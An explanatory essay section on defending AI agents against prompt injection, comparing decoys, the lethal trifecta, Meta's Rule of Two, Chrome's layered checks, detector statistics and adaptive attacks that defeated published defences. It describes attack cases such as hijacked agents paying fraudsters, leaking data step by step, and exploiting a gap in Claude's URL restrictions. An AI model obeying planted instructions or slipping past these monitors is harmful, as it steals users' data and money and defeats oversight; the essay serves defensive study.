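A decoy is a fake record, password or tool that no legitimate task needs, so any use of it is suspicious. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, placed fake credentials among the text an agent reads and scanned its replies for them. If there are m real credentials and k decoys, and the attacker takes one at random, the probability of detection is

k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

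where β is the chance that the scanner misses a leaked decoy. With two real credentials, eight decoys and a β of 0.01, this is about 79%. The formula fails if the attacker can tell which credentials are real.

In Chauhan and Revankar's tests on existing attack collections, the decoys alone caught 30% of attacks and caused no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. The scanner did not examine the details of tool calls, which they call a severe blind spot. This version would miss the theft in case B, which would go through an email tool.

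Decoy tools would cover some of that gap. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) added fake tools that an agent should never call when handling a legitimate request, but tested only whether the software works as designed, not how many attacks it catches. According to *Optional Traps* (2026), few studies of decoys against AI attackers include a comparison without decoys.

Plants have a similar defence, related to the guard mechanism, which uses a non-functional copy of a guarded protein. *Learning the language of plant immunity* explains that a guarded protein faces conflicting pressures. The plant does better if pathogens can't bind to the protein, unless a guard is present, in which case it does better if they can, because binding reveals them. The copy avoids this conflict because the plant can leave it open to attack.

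A fake credential works in much the same way. It can reveal an attack without anyone recognising the attacker, and one decoy may catch many different attacks, but it doesn't catch an attacker who never touches it. The comparison is weaker for decoys that legitimate work might touch. A fake customer in the company's list would appear in every legitimate mailing to all customers, so the alarm should go off only when that record leaves the company unexpectedly.

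### Cases C, D and F

| Measure | C: fraudster's account number | D: order to email the customer list, in a trusted folder | F: user's mistaken order to delete the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of irreversible actions | Asks, but the user may not recognise the fraud | Asks | Asks |
| Payment limit | Caps the loss | No effect | No effect |
| Undo system | No effect once the money has gone | No effect | Restores the archive |
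| Outbound check | No effect | Blocks the email | No effect |
| Decoy customer record | No effect | Raises an alarm if the check covers email | No effect |

In case C, the origin and task tests both let the payment through. A harm test that holds the first payment to any new account, much as pH delayed suspicious programs, can do better, but only if someone uses the delay to call the supplier.

Case D is easier, because an outbound check doesn't depend on who wrote the instruction or where it was stored. But the check would also stop the managing director from sending the customer list to the company's auditor. Case F is the clearest success for the harm test, because an undo system lets the deletion proceed and keeps a copy.

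### Can harm be defined without authority?

The director's email illustrates a general objection to harm tests. If the same action can be theft or ordinary business, as in Siu and colleagues' examples, a harm test must also check who authorised it. Calling an action harmful because nobody authorised it would add nothing to an authority test, much as "danger" added nothing to the explanation of allergies.

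Anthropic's experience supports the objection. A version of the classifier that received only tool calls, not the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The version Anthropic chose reads the user's messages, and it fails mainly by misjudging consent.

A company can limit its losses without deciding which actions are harmful. If the payment tool is capped at $20,000 a day, a hijacked agent can't send more than that in a day, no matter who hijacked it or how. O'Reilly recommends starting by asking what the worst outcome could be if an action ran when it shouldn't. Someone with authority still has to set the limit, but they can do so in advance, when planted text can't influence the decision.

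This reply works well for money. A payment limit works without anyone having to distinguish the fraudster in case C from the real supplier, though the fraudster can still take a payment below the limit. The reply works less well for secrets, because one leaked password may give access to everything. Anthropic therefore designed auto mode never to approve sending sensitive data outside, even at the user's request. A user who wants to send it must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

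### Harm without a single damaging step

All these measures work best when a single action causes the harm. An agent might reveal a password one character at a time, with each reply looking harmless. Chauhan and Revankar tested this with 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each. Decoys caught 6% of the leaks, and a safety classifier that judged each turn separately caught 12%. A monitor that added up the estimated leakage over the conversation caught 90% without blocking any harmless conversations. It missed some short conversations that ended before the total reached the limit. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new session, unless the system stored it between sessions.

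A biased summary is harder to defend against. Suppose planted text leads an agent to describe one supplier's offers a little more favourably in every monthly report. Each report may be defensible, and the company loses money only when a manager relies on them to choose a supplier. No tool call exceeds a limit, no data leaves the company, and an undo system has nothing to restore. Shi and colleagues explicitly state that Progent cannot prevent such attacks. A company could compare the agent's recommendations with a person's over many months, but this would reveal a change in behaviour before it showed any harm.

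## Combining origin and behaviour

A system that tests both the origin of inputs and the agent's behaviour can step in only when both tests give a warning, which interrupts users less, or whenever either does, which lets fewer attacks through. The best-known rules for agent security, from 2025, require both warnings, while Google's agent in the Chrome browser mostly steps in on either one.

### The lethal trifecta

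Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three features of an agent that together let an attacker steal a user's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent that lacks any one of them can't be used for this theft, whatever instructions the attacker plants.

Willison recommends removing one ability because he doesn't trust detection. Companies that sell filters often say their products catch 95% of attacks. He calls that a failing grade in security, since an attacker can keep trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts.

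The ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released for ChatGPT in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests by fixed rules, so no model has to judge them. Planted text can still reach ChatGPT and distort its answers. OpenAI's security chief said the mode was meant for people at higher risk, because it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison welcomed it but noted that its existence implies the default settings don't reliably stop a determined data thief.

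### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft of data. In invoice case C, the agent pays a fraudster without revealing any secret. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore broadens the third ability. Under this rule, an agent working without supervision may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
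- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's example is an email assistant that needs all three. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent's permissions may also change partway through a session. For example, it can browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems.

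The invoice agent has all three properties too. Restricting it to trusted sources would not stop the attack in case D, where the instruction is in the company's own folder. An agent in a test environment can't pay anyone. That leaves human approval of each payment, which people tend to give too easily. Meta concedes that some valuable uses, such as agents that run in the background, don't fit the rule well, and hopes that other models can eventually give the approval.

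Willison objects in *Prompt injection* that the rule lets an agent combine untrusted input with the ability to change things, which can do harm even without private data. Meta could answer that anything worth damaging counts as a sensitive system. This would meet the objection, but someone would then have to list every sensitive system correctly.

### Sources and sinks

OpenAI uses a similar idea from software security called source-sink analysis. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party.

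OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why the company doesn't rely on filtering the source. The most effective attacks now resemble confidence tricks more than commands, so a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context it needs. One such attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked half the time in testing.

OpenAI therefore also limits what a deceived agent can do. A check called Safe Url looks for requests that would pass information from the conversation to a third party. When it finds one, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and looks for another way to do the task. Unusually, this check uses the provenance of the outgoing data instead of the provenance of the instruction, so it can work even when the instruction came from a trusted source, as in case D.

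### What the two-signal model adds

In Bretscher and Cohn's model, a lymphocyte also needs two signals before it responds, but both must concern the same antigen. The Rule of Two has no such condition, so if an agent reads a newsletter and later pays the rent in the same session, the payment needs approval even if the newsletter had no influence on it. Bretscher objected similarly to theories based on danger, because an alarm with no information about its cause can activate the wrong T cells.

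CaMeL and FIDES connect origin and behaviour by tracking which data influenced which action. This requires more software, and the labels sometimes get lost, but a system that can trace the newsletter's influence doesn't have to ask about the rent. The comparison with immunology usefully draws attention to a choice that designers might overlook, but it isn't evidence that linking origin and behaviour works better.

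Designers should not copy the other half of the model, in which a lymphocyte that keeps receiving only the first signal becomes inactive. The equivalent defence would learn to trust any sender whose messages had never led to a dangerous action, and a fraudster could easily fool it by sending genuine invoices for a few months first.

### Google's agent in Chrome

In December 2025, Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, described how Google protects an agent that clicks and types on websites for the user. The model that plans each step reads web pages, so planted text can influence it. Google surrounds it with several checks:

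1. A gating function decides which sites are relevant to the task. It puts them into two groups, sites the agent may only read and sites where it may also click and type. The function never sees untrusted web content.
2. Chrome hides content from other sites, such as an advertisement embedded in a shop's page, from the model.
3. A classifier scans every page for prompt injection while the planner works.
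4. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. It sees only a description of the action, so text on a page can't address it directly.
5. The agent asks the user before it opens banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password. It also tries to ask before it makes a purchase or sends a message.

If the critic rejects an action, the planner tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. A fixed rule also prevents the model from opening web addresses it made up, because these could carry stolen data.

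Unlike an ordinary origin test, the limits on sites admit a site because it is relevant to the task, which doesn't make its content trustworthy. They work well when planted text tries to send data to an unrelated site, but they don't help when the attack stays within a permitted one. For example, a customer review on a shop's page might tell the agent to buy something else, and the agent is allowed to click on that site. Similarly, an agent that uses webmail could send the customer list in case B without leaving the mail site, so the critic or the user would have to stop it.

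Case C would probably get past both the critic and the user, as it does with other judge models and approval requests.

Google first released a simpler version that tracks only the sites where the agent may act. Parker gives no detection or false alarm rates, but expects to adjust the checks to reduce "unnecessary friction". Some friction is inevitable in this design because any check can stop an action, so each new check can add false alarms.

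### The arithmetic of two detectors

Suppose an agent reads a million inputs, ten of which are hijackings. Each of two detectors catches 90% of hijackings and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. If their errors are independent, combining them gives the following results.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Hijackings caught | False alarms | Alarms to check per hijacking caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 9 | about 10,000 | about 1,100 |
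| Both detectors flag the input | 8.1 | about 100 | about 13 |
| Either detector flags the input | 9.9 | about 19,900 | about 2,000 |

Raising an alarm only when both detectors fire loses about one hijacking in ten but removes 99% of the false alarms. Raising one when either fires catches nearly every hijacking but almost doubles the false alarms.

Claude Code's two-stage permission classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the share of overreaching actions that the classifier missed.

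The two detectors have to be independent on harmless inputs and, separately, on hijackings. It is doubtful that they are independent on harmless inputs, because an unusual but legitimate request can trigger both. If half of the harmless inputs that one detector flags also trigger the other, requiring both to flag an input leaves about 5,000 false alarms instead of 100.

An attacker can break the independence on purpose. Suppose the attacker finds a trusted channel, as in case D, and the origin detector catches only 10% of the attacks. A system that accepts either warning then still catches 91% of hijackings, but one that requires both catches only 9%, because the attacker needs to fool just one detector to evade it. Pathogens that suppress danger signals exploit the same weakness in an immune response that needs two signals.

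Acting on a warning from either detector gives weaker protection if the same text gets past both, which is more likely if they use the same language model. For example, if each detector catches nine out of ten hijackings and both miss the same ones, together they still catch only nine out of ten.

### Why rare attacks cause so many false alarms

The large number of false alarms comes mainly from the rarity of hijackings. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks in 2000. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real attacks. If I means an intrusion and A an alarm, the probability that an alarm is real is

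P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Axelsson imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. The base rate is 20 in a million. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. The detection rate matters much less. If the detector with the lower false alarm rate caught 70% of intrusions instead of all of them, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

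Based on studies of control rooms in power stations and factories, Axelsson thought most operators would lose faith in a system well before half of its alarms were false. He also mentioned the old advice that burglars should break in while a building is in normal use, because the guards are then used to false alarms.

### How common are planted instructions?

In April 2026, Google published a study of prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that stores 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. A simple search for typical phrases found mostly harmless text, such as articles about prompt injection, so Google had its Gemini model assess the matches and people review the results. This is another case of requiring several warnings before raising an alarm.

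Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, or requests that AI agents stay away. A few were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The number in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the total number of injections, and the archive leaves out most social media.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 suspicious phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million, which is close to the ten per million in the worked example. The pages belonged to only 285 sites, and the sites' own operators had written about 80% of the injections.

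Their search also illustrates Axelsson's point. Its false alarm rate was only nine per million, far lower than that of any classifier described so far, yet about 10,700 of the 20,350 pages it flagged were harmless.

Few of these injections would hijack an agent. In 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages, smaller models given a page as plain text followed the injected instructions most often, at 8% of the time. When the page's structure was preserved, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. If eight pages per million contain injections and models follow 8% of them, fewer than one injection per million pages would succeed.

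That average can be too high or too low. Khodayari and colleagues could find only injections that contained the phrases they searched for, so the true number may be higher. An attacker can also send planted text directly to a chosen company's mailbox, where the base rate depends on how much the attacker wants to get in.

### Comparisons on the same benchmark

Syed and colleagues warn that results for defences at different layers aren't directly comparable. The table shows why, even though all four defences ran on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The overall completion rates for FIDES are averages across the four applications, weighted by number of tasks.

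| Defence | Basis | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Origin of data | 152 cases; 0 cases | about 82%; about 52% |
| Task Shield | Judge model checks the task | 47.7%; 2.1% | 69.1%; 73.2% |
| MELON | Second run without the request | 16.1%; 0.24% | 80.4%; 68.0% |
| Tool filtering | Model selects tools in advance | 16.1%; 2.3% | 80.4%; 66.0% |

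Attacks on the undefended agent succeeded three times as often in the Task Shield tests as in the MELON tests. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of attacks, since the Task Shield figure is for the strongest of three attacks and the MELON figure is an average over four. Only the MELON and tool filtering results come from the same study. MELON did better on both measures, but it roughly doubled the cost of model calls.

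FIDES stopped every attack but caused the largest drop in completed tasks, while the three task-based defences let a few attacks through and caused a smaller drop or none. This fits how they work, since a fixed rule about origin blocks legitimate work that depends on outside text.

PACE, which traces outside influence and also checks each action against the user's request, is the best direct evidence for combining the two tests. It had the lowest attack success rate in most benchmark comparisons and reduced task completion only slightly. However, the check against the request provided most of the security, so adding the origin test helped only modestly on those benchmarks.

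### What happened when attackers adapted

Most of these figures come from attacks that were not tailored to the defence. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and 13 colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published tests in which attackers could adapt to 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from talking a model out of its rules. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12. Human testers, who competed for $20,000 in prizes, defeated all of them.

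In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a 2026 article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar cites this result as evidence against filters, instruction hierarchies and classifiers. He treats designs such as CaMeL, which separate the model's decisions from untrusted text, as another line of defence. The result therefore doesn't show how well those designs resist an adaptive attacker.

Someone attacking a fixed rule looks for something the rule permits. False data is the clearest example, since it succeeded against CaMeL far more often than injected instructions did. Attackers can also use exceptions to a rule. Anthropic had restricted which web addresses its Claude chat assistant could open, so that planted text couldn't make it send out private data. In July 2026, Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had found a gap in the restriction and extracted a user's name, home city and employer.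 Anthropic then closed the gap.

After Anthropic closed the gap in its fixed rules, rewording an attack was not enough to reopen it. A classifier retrained on a successful attack, however, may still miss a reworded version.

Model training has worked better in later tests than the 2025 result might suggest. In Anthropic's test with an adaptive attacker, no attack succeeded on the requests that Claude Fable 5.1 answered itself. Scanning incoming text made a single attempt much less likely to succeed, but a persistent attacker still got through at least once in nearly every scenario.

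Claude Code's auto mode also let no attack through with recent models, but the test covered only 72 scenarios. If these count as independent trials, a system that lets through about 4% of attacks would still let none through in one such test out of 20. Willison would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem, but wants more independent confirmation.

### Enforcement by design or layers of detectors

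Willison argues that removing one of the three abilities is the only reliable way to prevent data theft. The best reason for this view is that a fixed limit doesn't depend on recognising the attack. It works equally well against known and new attacks, and an attacker gains nothing by repeatedly attempting an action the software never permits. McKerchar similarly tells companies to assume that attackers will compromise the model, and to limit what it can reach.

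The companies that run agents for the public rely more on layered defences. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, OpenAI also called fixed guarantees "challenging" and hoped to reduce the risk by finding attacks and responding quickly. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) likewise describes prompt injection as a problem that a company can't solve once and for all.

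The best reason for layers is that people want agents with all three abilities. A user who asks an agent to read the mail, look up the account and pay the bill gets little from one that can do only two of these. Strict limits also tend to leave the hardest decisions to a person, and in Anthropic's study people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. McKerchar, who favours hard limits, has seen pilot projects fail because the agents were too restricted to be useful. He also found that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or a similar design.

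In practice, both sides use both methods. Chrome uses fixed rules alongside its classifiers, and OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode. The Frontier Model Forum recommends fixed controls that nothing in the model's input can override, along with classifiers, because fixed controls alone may reduce usefulness too much. The remaining disagreement is about whether good detectors justify giving an unsupervised agent all three abilities.

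Some attacks look like part of the user's own task. Willison describes a malicious software package whose instructions present it as an ordinary step in testing a program. Installing packages is part of a coding agent's job, so he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. A sandbox would not detect the package either, but the package could not steal private data from a sandbox that contained none and had no outside connection.
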